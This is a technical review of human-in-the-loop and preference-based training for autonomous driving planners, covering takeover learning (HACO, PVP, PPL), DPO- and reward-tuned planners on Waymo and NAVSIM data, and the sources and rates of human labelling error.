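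In the MetaDrive tests of all three methods, real people supervised the training. The cars then drove alone on roads that were not used in training.

| | HACO | HAIM-DRL | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of training session | 50 min | 65 min | about 1 hour |
| Steps under human control | 8,316 of 30,000 | 7,759 of 30,000 | 14,600 of 40,000 |
| Collisions during training | 30 | 30 | 77 |
| Successful test drives | 83% | 85% | 86% |
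| Collisions per test drive | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The clearest practical benefit of learning from takeovers is that it causes far fewer collisions during training. In the HACO study, the best ordinary reinforcement learner succeeded in 82% of test drives after a million training steps and about 2,770 collisions. Human supervision produced a similar policy with about one-ninetieth of the collisions.

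The final policies still drove poorly. All three averaged nearly one collision per drive, and a drive counts as successful if the car arrives, even if it hits something on the way. Peng and colleagues add 1 to the collision count for each time step in contact, so one long scrape may count several times. The human in their study averaged 0.39 by the same measure.

Some collisions happen even under supervision, because people miss dangers and make mistakes of their own. Peng and colleagues prove that the share of undesired actions during training, with later steps discounted, is at most

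share of steps with a missed bad action + (human error rate × share of steps under human control).

If the supervisor misses a bad action in 1% of steps, controls the car 37% of the time, and makes errors in 2% of those controlled steps, the limit is 1.7%. A missed bad action also affects what the car learns, because the method treats every step without a takeover as approved.

Takeovers are also a skewed sample of good driving, because people usually rescue a car by slowing it down. The HACO car learned to drive slowly and yield too often at intersections. Frequent short takeovers worked better than occasional long ones, which had a success rate of only 40% in a single run.

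The success rates don't support a ranking of the methods. HACO succeeded in 83% of drives in its own study but only 14% when Peng and colleagues tested it after a longer training run. Their drivers used a keyboard, while those in the original study used a steering wheel, and differences between supervisors may also matter. Peng and colleagues also report results for the best version of each policy found during training. Their participants knew how the simulator measured success, which may have influenced when they took over, even though the algorithm never received that measure.

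### Predicting the mistake before it happens

In PVP, the car learns from a takeover about the state in which it happens. If the human brakes early, the car never reaches the more dangerous states that would have followed, so it gets no correction there. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), by Cai and colleagues, predicts those states so that the car can get corrections for them too.

Once a second (every ten time steps), the simulator predicts where the car will go if it keeps repeating its current action. The screen shows this path as a row of dots. The supervisor takes over if the dots lead to a collision or off the road, and otherwise lets the car continue. The supervisor doesn't have to work out the car's path and can step in before the danger is close.

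Suppose the car is approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second. The human brakes 30 metres from the lorry, where the policy would have held its speed. PPL predicts that holding speed would have put the car 28, 26, 24 and then 22 metres from the lorry. It then stores five comparisons, one for the real state and one for each predicted state, each ranking braking above holding speed. The number of predicted states is the preference horizon L, which is 4 here. In a takeover lasting ten steps, PPL repeats this at every step and stores 50 comparisons.

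The training loss has two parts:

loss = −log σ(β log π(a⁺|s̃) − β log π(a⁻|s̃)) − log π(a⁺|s),

where σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), a⁺ is the human's action, a⁻ is the policy's action, s is the real state and s̃ is any state in the stored comparisons. The first part is the DPO loss without a reference policy. The second is ordinary imitation, which applies only to states where the human really acted.

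The comparison term has a weak effect at β = 0.1, the value Cai and colleagues use. Suppose the policy gives holding speed a probability of 0.6 and braking 0.1. If training swaps these probabilities, the comparison term falls from 0.79 to 0.61, while the imitation term falls from 2.30 to 0.51. Imitation therefore dominates in the real states, and the comparisons matter most in the predicted states, where there is nothing to imitate.

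### How far to copy a correction

Copying a correction forward assumes that, a moment later, it would still be better than the policy's action. This is plausible for braking but less so for a swerve, because the right response half a second later may be to steer back. A longer horizon includes the most dangerous states, which a short one leaves out, but it also produces more doubtful labels.

Cai and colleagues express this trade-off as a limit on how much worse the trained policy can be than the human. With J as the expected return, they prove that

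J(human) − J(policy) ≤ U/(1 − γ) × [√((e + 4(βM + log 2)δ_pref)/(2β) + βM²/8) + 2δ_dist].

The two δ terms are distances between probability distributions, ranging from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). δ_dist compares the states in the stored comparisons with those the policy visits, and should shrink as L grows. δ_pref compares the stored pairs of actions with the pairs that the human and the policy would have produced in those states, and should grow with L. The remaining terms are e, the training error; U, the largest difference in Q-value between two actions in one state; and M, the largest difference in their log-probabilities.

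The bound explains why a middle value of L should work best, but it is too loose to guarantee good driving. By the definition of U, no policy can be worse than the human by more than U/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when the expression in square brackets is below 1. With β = 0.1, M = 2, no training error and δ_dist = 0, a δ_pref of only 0.05 brings the expression to 0.97.

In MetaDrive experiments, success rose as L went from 2 to 4, then levelled off and fell, as predicted. With L between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000. The best horizon was therefore about 0.4 seconds, whereas many traffic conflicts develop over several seconds. Cai and colleagues used an L of 6 for one of the two robot-arm tasks, so the best value probably has to be found separately for each task.

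### Real drivers and simulated experts

Cai and colleagues ran the main MetaDrive comparison twice, once with five students with driving licences as supervisors and once with a neural network as a simulated expert. Training lasted 10,000 steps, except that PPL had 6,000 with the simulated expert. Behaviour cloning used 20,000 recorded expert steps. ThriftyDAgger is a version of DAgger that asks for help in unfamiliar or risky states.

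| Method | Success, real drivers | Steps under human control | Success, simulated expert | Steps under expert control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 76% | 2,900 | 80% | 1,200 |
| PVP | 46% | 4,900 | 56% | 2,500 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 45% | 3,200 | 49% | 2,900 |
| HACO | 11% | 6,300 | 36% | 2,600 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0% | 20,000 | 12% | 20,000 |
| The expert alone | 95% | – | 83% | – |

With real drivers, a PPL session took 12 minutes. The person was in control for 29% of the steps, or about three and a half minutes, but had to watch throughout. PPL's lead over PVP is 30 percentage points, far more than the 7 or 8 points of variation between training runs for each method. Cai and colleagues plot the safety cost of each training drive but give no total, so we can't compare PPL's collisions with the 30 to 77 in the earlier studies.

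The results with real drivers are better evidence for learning without a reward than those with the simulated expert. The simulated expert was trained by reinforcement learning for 20 million steps with an explicit reward and a limit on collisions, so its decisions reflect that reward even though a policy that learns from it receives none directly. It also takes over whenever the predicted path contains a collision, leaves the road or is too slow. It never gets tired or distracted, and it judges exactly the prediction that PPL uses for its labels.

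Simulated experts make it easy to test which part of the method matters. The full method succeeded in 81% of drives, and imitation alone in 42%. Success fell to 45% when random actions replaced the human-preferred actions in the comparisons, and to 38% when they replaced the rejected ones. These versions serve the same purpose as the wrong-reward tests for offline learning, and here wrong information removed nearly all of the method's advantage over imitation.

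Imitating the copied corrections without comparing them with anything gave only 36%, worse than leaving them out. The copied action is often not what the expert would do in the predicted state, so it is a bad example to imitate. But it can still be better than what the policy was about to do, which is all a comparison requires. *TakeAD* (2025) applies a similar idea to planners, pairing the expert's takeover with the planner's own output.

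PPL does not need a perfect prediction. When Cai and colleagues replaced the simulator with a simple formula for the car's motion that treats all other traffic as stationary, the success rate fell only from 81% to 78%. PPL also outperformed the other methods in MetaDrive when the predicted states contained added random errors of up to 25%. Other vehicles' speeds change little over a few tenths of a second, but a stationary-traffic prediction would be much less accurate around fast cross-traffic or over a longer horizon.

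All PPL experiments took place in simulation, and the method assumes that the supervisor always demonstrates the right action. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) addresses the first limit by applying human-in-the-loop learning to real-world driving, and *Improving While Deployed* (2026) addresses the second by learning from imperfect takeovers. Imperfect takeovers are a particular problem for PPL because, with L = 4, one wrong action by the supervisor produces five wrong comparisons.

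## Do comparisons improve planners trained on recorded driving?

Comparisons raise the scores of planners first trained on recorded driving, usually by a modest amount. Nearly all of these scores come from single plans on recorded scenes, and several studies used the same formula to help choose the training examples and to measure the improvement. There is much less evidence that the tuned planners drive better over a whole trip.

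### The usual recipe

Researchers first train a planner to imitate recorded drives. They then adjust it with another signal, a stage that Yang and colleagues call post-training. A penalty usually keeps the adjusted planner close to the imitation-trained version. In preference tuning, the planner proposes several trajectories for the same scene and a labeller picks the better ones. A loss such as DPO then makes those trajectories more probable.

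A recording shows only one drive per scene, so the comparisons have to come from people, a written rule, or a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text as input and outputs text).

Most of the tests are open-loop. The planner is given a recorded scene and outputs a trajectory for the next four or five seconds, and a formula scores it. In a closed-loop test, the car carries out its plan, observes the result and plans again, so errors can compound. A planner that drifts 10 centimetres to the left every second is off by 40 centimetres after four seconds, which most formulas penalise little or not at all. After a minute without correction, the car is six metres off course.

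### How people rated Waymo's scenes

The main public source of human judgements is *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo. It contains 4,021 twenty-second segments of rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter falling over in front of the car. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, automatic filters kept about 0.1% of the driving, and people then discarded 70% of what was left.

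For each rated segment, a labeller finds the moment when the car has to make an important decision. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible trajectories for the next five seconds, and software narrows these to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The labeller selects three, at least one of them good, and scores each from 0 to 10.

Raters start every trajectory at 10 points. They subtract 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They may subtract more when several problems occur together. These scores can also be turned into comparisons, since three trajectories with different scores give three preference pairs.

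The points system brings back the fixed weights that comparisons were supposed to avoid. Under the basic deductions, a trajectory loses as many points for one safety violation as for one needless brake plus one inefficient manoeuvre. Raters still judge whether a trajectory is unsafe, but Waymo decided in advance how many points to deduct if it is.

The rater feedback score measures how closely a new plan matches the rated trajectories. It checks the plan's position after three and five seconds. For a rated trajectory with s points, the result at each time is

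s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0),

where m is the larger of two ratios: the lengthwise error divided by its tolerance, and the sideways error divided by its tolerance. If the rated trajectory starts at 11 metres per second or more, the tolerances are 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. They shrink at lower speeds, down to half. The plan gets the best result among the three rated trajectories at each time. The final score is the average over the two times, or 4 if the average is lower.

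Suppose raters gave 10 points to waiting behind the lorry. A planner also waits, but it is 5 metres behind the rated position after three seconds and 7 metres behind after five. The first error is 1.25 times the tolerance, so the score at three seconds is 10 × 0.1^0.25 = 5.6. The second error is within the tolerance, so the score at five seconds is the full 10. The final score is the average of the two, 7.8.

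The feedback score is fairer than average displacement error, the mean distance between a plan and one target trajectory, because several different plans can score well. Across 19 planners submitted to Waymo's public leaderboard, Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the two measures. They also checked that the feedback score rose as they added features they expected to help, and it went from 7.14 to 7.39 after they added training on rare scenes, extra cameras and repeated sampling.

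But the formula doesn't account for other vehicles. Suppose a car travelling at 11 metres per second has to stop two metres behind a stationary lorry, and raters gave that stop 10 points. A plan that stops 3.5 metres further forward would end up 1.5 metres inside the lorry, but it also scores 10 because its error is within both tolerances. A plan that resembles no rated trajectory scores 4, whether it is a sensible manoeuvre or a crash.

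### Tuning on human judgements

A planner can learn from human feedback without a learned reward or any comparisons during training. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to make a planner more aggressive, so that it would, for example, overtake a cyclist instead of following. They used records of drivers taking over from the car to find situations where driving style matters. They then used rules to pick out the key moments, and people checked a random sample. This produced 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving.

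Their method, TrajHF, samples eight trajectories for each scene and gives each one the reward

−0.5 × average distance from the human's trajectory − 0.5 × distance at the final point.

The researchers wrote the reward as an explicit formula, and human judgement affects training only through the choice of clips. In effect, TrajHF uses reinforcement learning to imitate a selected group of drives.

The learning step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It subtracts the group's average reward from each trajectory's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four trajectories have rewards of 10, 8, 8 and 6, the results are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the first trajectory more probable and the last less probable. If all four have the same reward, the planner learns nothing from that scene.

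Li and colleagues used comparisons only in the evaluation. Five professional annotators compared each tuned planner with the untuned one on 199 clips, without knowing which was which. They judged TrajHF at least as good as the untuned planner at the aggressive style in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for a planner that simply imitated the same clips. Both figures overstate the benefit of tuning, because they count ties as successes and because the researchers had selected clips where the untuned planner was far from the desired style. The gap between the figures is more informative. TrajHF also reduced the average displacement error on ordinary driving from 1.04 to 0.91, while imitation raised it to 1.23.

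The annotators judged style, so these results don't show that the driving was safe. The paper's headline score of 93.95 on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving, doesn't show this either. The planner that earned it was trained without the company's clips, and it generated 100 candidates for each scene and filtered them, so the score reflects the planner's design and the filter, not the human feedback.

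*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Waymo's ratings as the reward. Its method, DIAL, doesn't train a reward model either. It puts the raters' trajectories and points into a modified version of the feedback formula, so it can compute a reward only for scenes that people have already rated, whereas a learned reward model could at least estimate rewards for new ones.

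Lu and colleagues changed the formula because a planner could exploit it. They added checks at one, two and four seconds, because the original checks only two moments and a plan could deviate from the rated trajectories between them. They also replaced the best of the three results, one for each rated trajectory, with a weighted sum. If the rated trajectories have 10, 6 and 4 points, a plan that matches only the first now gets 6.8 instead of 10, one that matches only the second gets 1.2 instead of 6, and one that matches only the third gets 0.5 instead of 4.

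A larger obstacle was that planners trained by imitation produced too few good trajectories to choose from. Lu and colleagues drew 128 trajectories per scene from each of four such planners and kept the one with the highest feedback score, but all four planners still scored below the recorded drives, which average 8.13. DIAL therefore trains its planner to respond to eight intents, including turning, changing lane, speeding up and slowing down. When the 128 trajectories were spread across all eight intents, the best scored 9.14. A car couldn't select trajectories this way on the road, because the selection requires the ratings, but the result shows that the planner could now produce good ones.

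During tuning, DIAL samples two trajectories for each of eight intents and compares all 16. Lu and colleagues tuned the planner on 338 rated sequences, and its score on another 100 test sequences rose from 7.70 to 8.21. When all 16 trajectories shared one intent, the best test score was 7.99, and performance later declined. In one of these versions, the score on the training scenes kept rising while the test score fell, which suggests that the planner was fitting the formula or the particular scenes.

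The gain is probably real but somewhat overstated. Lu and colleagues used the same 100 sequences to choose when to stop training and to compare seven versions of the reward. The versions' best scores ranged from 7.83 to 8.21, and the unmodified formula reached 7.99.

### When a written rule picks the winner

Rules are cheap enough to judge thousands of trajectories per scene. On NAVSIM, the usual rule is the benchmark's own score, the PDM score. It follows a four-second plan while the other traffic moves as it did in the recording, and computes

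(no at-fault collision) × (stays on the road) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12.

Each part lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the car behind the lorry can wait or squeeze out. Neither plan causes a collision or leaves the road, and both are comfortable. Waiting gets 0.5 for progress and 1 for time to collision. Squeezing out gets 1 for progress, but 0 for time to collision because it comes too close to another car.

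| Weights (progress, time to collision, comfort) | Waiting | Squeezing out | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 2 | 0.79 | 0.58 | Waiting |
| 5, 2, 2 | 0.72 | 0.78 | Squeezing out |

The planner is trained on the resulting pair, which records only which trajectory won. An engineer's weights still determined the winner, so the method makes the same trade-offs between objectives as a written reward, but they are less visible.

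In *DriveDPO*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to a planner that picks from 8,192 fixed trajectories. They first train it towards a mixture of similarity to the human's trajectory and a high PDM score. For each DPO update, they sample 1,024 trajectories. The winner is the one that does best on the mixture. The loser is the one closest to the human's trajectory among those with a PDM score below 0.3, so the planner learns to reject trajectories that look human but are dangerous.

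Imitation alone scored 82.5. Adding the rule to the first stage raised this to 88.8, and DPO raised it to 90.0, so most of the improvement came before any comparisons were used. The choice of pairs mattered, because DPO reached only 89.3 when the loser was the trajectory that did worst on the mixture. Some of the last 1.2 points may come from longer training, since the DPO stage ran for ten extra passes over the data and kept the first stage's loss.

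Shang and colleagues used the same PDM score to label the pairs and to measure the result. A higher score after training shows that DPO can optimise a known formula, which is useful, but it gives little information about risks that the formula omits. They acknowledge this limitation.

EMPlan, from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, relies on the same rule but doesn't need pairs. It considers the quarter of its trajectories closest to the human's and computes

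reward = 0.1 × log(similarity to the human) + 0.5 × log(no collision) + 0.5 × log(stays on the road) + log(the weighted average in the PDM score).

A trajectory that scores above −0.6 counts as desirable, and one that scores below −1.0 counts as undesirable. Training with the Kahneman–Tversky optimization loss then makes the planner more likely to produce desirable trajectories and less likely to produce undesirable ones. These labels are more like a thumbs up or down than a comparison between trajectories.

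The thresholds matter as much as the weights. If we leave out the small similarity term, waiting behind the lorry has a reward of log 0.79 = −0.23, and squeezing out has a reward of log 0.58 = −0.54. Both count as desirable under EMPlan's thresholds, so its labels wouldn't teach the planner to prefer waiting.

Tuning raised EMPlan's PDM score from 88.3 to 89.6, but Chen and colleagues always combined the new loss with direct training on the scores or the reward. They report no results for either part alone, so it isn't clear how much the desirable and undesirable labels contributed.

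### When a vision-language model picks the winner

A vision-language model can judge many trajectories without a hand-written formula. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for this. The planner generates 12 trajectories for each scene. Gemini receives recent camera images, a map-like picture of each trajectory, the car's speed and its route. It describes the scene, identifies hazards, recommends a manoeuvre and then picks one trajectory. Pairing that choice with each of the other 11 gives 11 preference pairs for DPO.

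Before the DPO stage, Xu and colleagues also trained the planner to imitate the trajectory that human judges rated highest in each Waymo scene. The table shows what each step added. Lower displacement error is better.

| Training | Feedback score | Displacement error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original planner | 7.29 | 3.20 |
| Model-made pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitation of the top-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 |
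| Imitation, then human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation, then model-made pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 |

Imitating a trajectory that people had rated highly accounts for 0.55 of the total gain of 0.87, and model-made pairs added the other 0.32. Human pairs used in place of the model-made ones added 0.17. Without the imitation step, the model-made pairs raised the feedback score only slightly and increased the displacement error.

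Xu and colleagues suggest that the human pairs did less well partly because they were noisy, but their experiment can't isolate the effect of noise because the human and Gemini pairs also differed in number and source. People rated three trajectories per scene, which gives only three pairs, compared with 11 from Gemini. Gemini also judged the planner's own trajectories, while the human raters judged those of a different prediction model. DPO generally works best on samples from the policy being tuned, so Gemini's pairs may have had an advantage. A fair test would have people and Gemini judge the same pairs.

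Which source was better also depends on the measure. Human pairs gave a displacement error 0.21 metres lower, but model-made pairs gave a feedback score 0.15 higher. Human pairs should help with displacement error in particular, because it is measured against the top-rated human trajectory, which those pairs include as a winner. The feedback score does not rise with further accuracy once a plan is within the tolerances. Neither result settles whether humans or Gemini judged driving better. The trajectories Gemini chose scored only 7.30, compared with 7.23 for those to which the untuned planner assigned the highest probability.

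The source of the human training labels in *VL-DPO* is also somewhat unclear. According to *WOD-E2E*, Waymo released ratings only for the 479 validation segments and kept those for the test set private. *VL-DPO* lists 2,037 training and 479 validation examples and says each has three rated trajectories. It describes the evaluation ratings as held out but doesn't specify which set supplied the ratings for tuning.

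Five of the six researchers work at Waymo, so they may have had unpublished ratings for the training set. If they instead divided the validation set, as Lu and colleagues did, they tested on far fewer than 479 scenes. Any overlap between the tuning and test scenes would inflate the results for imitation and human pairs most, because both methods train directly on the rated trajectories.

### Pairs from demonstrations and takeovers

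Some preference pairs need no separate labelling. Tian and Goel (2025), whose work Xu and colleagues cite as an earlier use of DPO in motion forecasting, derive preferences from the demonstrations the model had already learned from. This takes little extra work and can cover every recorded scene. But when the winner is chosen for its closeness to the recorded drive, the labels reflect danger no better than imitation does.

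TakeAD turns takeovers into pairs much as the simulator methods do, and takeovers are more closely tied to the planner's own failures. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator, Yang and colleagues list a success rate of 40.8% and a driving score of 71.4 for TakeAD. DriveDPO's figures are 30.6% and 62.0. The driving score combines route completion with penalties for violations. The two methods tune different planners, so the gap doesn't show that takeovers make better pairs than rules.

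DriveDPO's own closed-loop test has a similar problem. The best of the four older planners it was compared with succeeded on 30.0% of the 220 routes, and DriveDPO beat that by only about one route. Shang and colleagues didn't test their planner on Bench2Drive without the DPO stage. The before-and-after gains for TrajHF, DIAL, DriveDPO, EMPlan and VL-DPO all come from open-loop tests. Yang and colleagues class the original NAVSIM benchmark as open-loop too, even though it simulates the plan, because neither the planner nor the traffic can react.

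### Reinforcement learning without human trajectories

The strongest alternative to this approach doesn't use comparisons. *DriveZero* (2026), from a team at the car maker Xiaomi, trains a driving policy by trial and error in simulation and then teaches a camera-based planner to copy it. The recordings supply the starting scenes and, during training, the points the car should reach, but neither the policy nor the planner learns to imitate how a human got there.

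Engineers wrote the reward. At each time step it is

penalty for serious events + goal bonus + (product of six quality scores) / 110,

where a serious event ends the drive and cancels the other two parts. The six scores lie between 0 and 1 and cover safety, traffic rules and comfort. A training drive lasts up to 110 steps, so perfect driving earns 1 in total from the last part. Because the scores are multiplied, one score of zero removes the whole quality reward for that step, however good the other five are. This avoids some of the trade-offs in a weighted sum, but the designers still had to set the penalties and define each score.

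Training ran for about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, with nearly 200,000 simulated worlds in parallel. The Xiaomi team tested the policy in closed loop on nuPlan, in scenarios lasting 15 seconds. With traffic replayed from the recordings, it scored 95.2 on the main test set and 90.0 on a harder one, compared with 93.5 and 86.0 for the recorded human drives. These scores are better evidence of driving ability than an open-loop score, although the policy received the exact positions of other road users, which a real car has to estimate.

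The planner that learned from this policy uses only cameras. The table compares it with the two rule-tuned planners on NAVSIM.

| Planner | No at-fault collision | Stays on road | Time to collision | Progress | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveDPO before DPO | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| DriveDPO | 98.5 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 84.3 | 90.0 |
| EMPlan | 98.4 | 97.5 | 94.9 | 84.2 | 89.6 |
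| DriveZero | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero with extra simulated scenes | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 95.3 |
| Recorded human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

DriveZero also has a much larger vision network than the other planners, trained on huge collections of images before it learned to plan, so its lead over them doesn't show that reinforcement learning beats comparisons. In a closer test, *DriveZero* reports that the same camera planner does better when trained on the simulated policy's trajectories, with varied destinations, than on human ones. Like the other two planners, DriveZero also learns from the benchmark's own score, which it uses to choose among its 64 proposed trajectories.

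The best version of DriveZero gets a higher PDM score than the recorded human because it makes more progress, even though it does worse on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. The human's safety figures are perfect partly because the traffic in the test moves exactly as it did around the human's car. Still, if every at-fault collision counts as zero, DriveZero's collision figure of 99.2 means that about 100 of the roughly 12,000 test plans ended in an at-fault collision.

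## What mistakes do people make when they compare driving?

The flip rate ε is the fraction of preference labels that mark the wrong segment as better, so we can't measure it until we decide what makes a label wrong. A label can contradict the labeller's own considered view, the views of other people, or a benchmark's reward. Suppose a labeller watches one car wait behind a lorry and another overtake it, means to choose the overtaking car, and presses the wrong key. The label now favours the waiting car, which contradicts the labeller's own view. It also contradicts the benchmark if the benchmark rewards progress, but it matches most people's view if they would rather wait.

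Researchers can check a label against the labeller's own view by asking the same person again, but checking it against other people's views requires showing several people the same pair. Comparing the label with the benchmark requires only a scoring formula, so this test takes the least work and is the easiest to misread.

### Why labels go wrong

Labels can differ from what a researcher expects for at least five reasons, and repeating the question helps to tell them apart.

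| Cause | Driving example | Would the same person repeat the label? | Would other people agree with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The labeller prefers the waiting car but presses the key for the other one | Usually not | Usually not |
| Near-tie | One car creeps forward at a junction, the other stands still, and both are safe | About half the time | About half would |
| Missing information | The clip doesn't show a motorcycle in the car's blind spot | Yes | Yes, if they see the same clip |
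| Consistent bias | The labeller approves of overtaking on a blind bend because nothing happened to be coming | Yes | Often, because many people share the bias |
| Taste | The labeller likes a three-second gap that others find too long | Yes | Only those with the same taste |

Near-ties can remain in a dataset even after careful checking. For *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 5,730 trajectory pairs from NAVSIM scenes. One expert labelled the test pairs, and the team discarded any that were too ambiguous to judge, leaving 1,166 that should each have had a clear winner. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) still removed 304 of these (26%) as too ambiguous, although two researchers had worked on both papers. In many of the removed pairs, both trajectories were safe and differed only slightly in progress.

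When two segments are nearly tied, neither label is a mistake in the usual sense. If their total rewards differ by 0.1, for example, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will split 52 to 48. Such a label does harm when a training method treats it as a firm ranking.

A labeller watching a screen can't feel the car brake, so they are missing information about how comfortable the ride is. Song and colleagues left one comfort measure out of their analysis partly because people can't judge comfort reliably by eye.

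Giving raters more information can itself bias their judgements. In Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset, Xu and colleagues let raters move through the whole recording and see what other road users did after the moment of decision. This helps them spot collisions, but it could also make a reckless plan look good if the danger never materialised. The other road users were also reacting to what the recorded car actually did, so a plan that cuts in front of a van may look like a collision even though the van's driver would have braked. A second rater with the same recording would probably make the same mistake, so high agreement between raters wouldn't rule out this bias.

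### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

If people wanted to be driven the way they drive, researchers could check preference labels against each labeller's own driving. Basu (2019), in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, tested this idea in a simulator study, which she and her co-authors also published as *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?*

Basu had fifteen students each drive a 9.6-mile route with a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. In a second session, they sat as passengers while a simulated autonomous car performed four tasks, including lane changes and turns at junctions. They experienced each task in four styles: their own recorded driving, another participant's driving, an aggressive style and a defensive style. Basu didn't tell them that one of the styles was theirs, and she changed the scenery, reordered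 the tasks and smoothed the steering on the expressway so that they wouldn't recognise their own driving. She scored how defensive each style was from features such as following distance, braking distance and speed in turns.

On average, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one task. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks: a lane change with a fast car approaching in the next lane, and a left turn at traffic lights. On another lane change, participants on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own, because several had driven more cautiously than the defensive car.

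Most participants nevertheless believed they were choosing their own style. On each task, 80% to 93% gave their highest rating to the style they thought was most like theirs, but 46% to 67% had misidentified it. The defensiveness of the style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they believed was theirs. The style they believed was theirs had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style. While watching their own driving, one participant complained that the car left more room than they would have.

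The study was small, and the simulator gave no sensation of movement, which may have affected how participants judged speed. The significance test also treats about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Still, the results are a good reason not to judge whether someone's labels are correct by how they drive or say they drive. A labelling project should also tell people whether to judge a clip as a passenger, as a driver or as another road user.

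A person's preferences can also change during a drive. In an example from Basu's thesis, a passenger first wants the car to let another driver merge, but then gets frustrated by that driver's behaviour and wants to speed up and overtake. A method that fits one fixed reward treats the later preference as noise, although both preferences were sincere. Basu developed a method that learns two rewards and how people switch between them. But when she tested it with real people, the two rewards learned for each person did not differ significantly, so the test is weak evidence that such changes are common.

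### How often do labellers disagree?

The most common figure, a disagreement rate of about 25% between labellers, comes from research on language models. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) attributes it to Dubois and colleagues (2023) and Coste and colleagues (2024). The paper also gives 5% to 38% as a realistic range for error rates, again from language-model research, citing the 25% disagreement as support. But its own experiments use simulated robots, and people may find it easier or harder to compare movements than pieces of text.

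A disagreement rate is also different from an error rate. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each labeller independently gets it wrong with probability ε. Two labellers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

disagreement rate = 2ε(1 − ε).

A disagreement rate of 25% then gives an ε of about 15%. But the rate would also be 25% if nobody made mistakes and 15% of people had the opposite taste. And if all the labellers shared a bias, they could agree every time and still be wrong.

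The two driving datasets with human judgements don't show how often raters disagree. Xu and colleagues describe Waymo's rating process in detail but report no rate of agreement. Song and colleagues used one annotator for the test set, an author with more than five years of research experience in autonomous driving, and acknowledge that they did not measure agreement between raters.

A single annotator can label consistently without representing how other drivers would judge. Song and colleagues refined a written guideline during labelling and then checked every label against it. With instructions based on the guideline, GPT-5 matched 82% of the expert's labels on pairs that differed only in progress. With a general prompt, it matched 55% of labels across the whole test set. These figures cover different sets of pairs, but the gap suggests that some labels depend on conventions in the guideline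 that another competent driver might not share.

To measure agreement, researchers need several people to judge the same pairs, as the drivers in Katz and colleagues' study did. Asking each person to judge some pairs twice would also help separate slips and near-ties from differences in taste.

### When people contradict the benchmark

When people compare driving, they often disagree with a benchmark for good reasons. Song and colleagues compared their expert's choices with the Extended PDM score, which adds lane keeping and other rules to the PDM score used on NAVSIM. The score matched the expert's choice on only 41.4% of the test pairs, which is worse than guessing.

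The benchmark's rules explain part of this result. Its lane-keeping score falls to zero if the car stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds, even if it is making room for a stopped vehicle. Its progress score compares the distance covered with that of a reference planner, whether or not slowing down was sensible. In 503 of the test pairs, the two trajectories differed only in progress, so the faster one always scored higher. The expert chose the slower one, which a person had driven, in 304 of those pairs (60.4%).

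In the other 663 pairs, one trajectory stayed closer to the lane centre and the other made more progress. The expert chose the human-driven trajectory in 91.7% of these pairs, whichever of the two it was. The human drivers may have understood things about the scene that the score didn't reflect. But the alternatives came from a fixed list of trajectories, so they may also have fitted the road less well in ways that the score didn't measure.

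Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked people a different question, whether a car's driving was reasonable. They took 10,732 segments of human driving that scored low under the benchmark's rules and split them into 33,577 two-second windows. Annotators judged only 15.3% of the windows to be driving failures. For example, they accepted a car that crossed a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck, but not one that stayed in the oncoming lane for too long. In a test set of 1,083 windows, the Extended PDM score ranked a reasonable window above an unreasonable one only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

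These figures show that the benchmark can be at fault when people contradict it. They don't show how often people contradict it in ordinary driving, because both teams deliberately looked for cases where the rules might fail.

The same question arises in robotics. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined human labels for a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen to a target position. The labels contradicted the benchmark reward in 60% of cases when the recordings came from human demonstrations, and in 55% when the recordings came from a policy trained to imitate. Yang and colleagues call these labels exceptionally noisy.

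Careless mistakes can't explain an error rate above 50%. A labeller who guesses every time is wrong 50% of the time, and anyone who pays some attention to the benchmark's goal should do better. If the true rate were 60%, reversing every label would give a dataset that agreed with the benchmark 60% of the time, so the labels would contain information about the reward, with the sign reversed. The labellers may have been judging something other than the benchmark's goal, such as how securely the hand held the pen.

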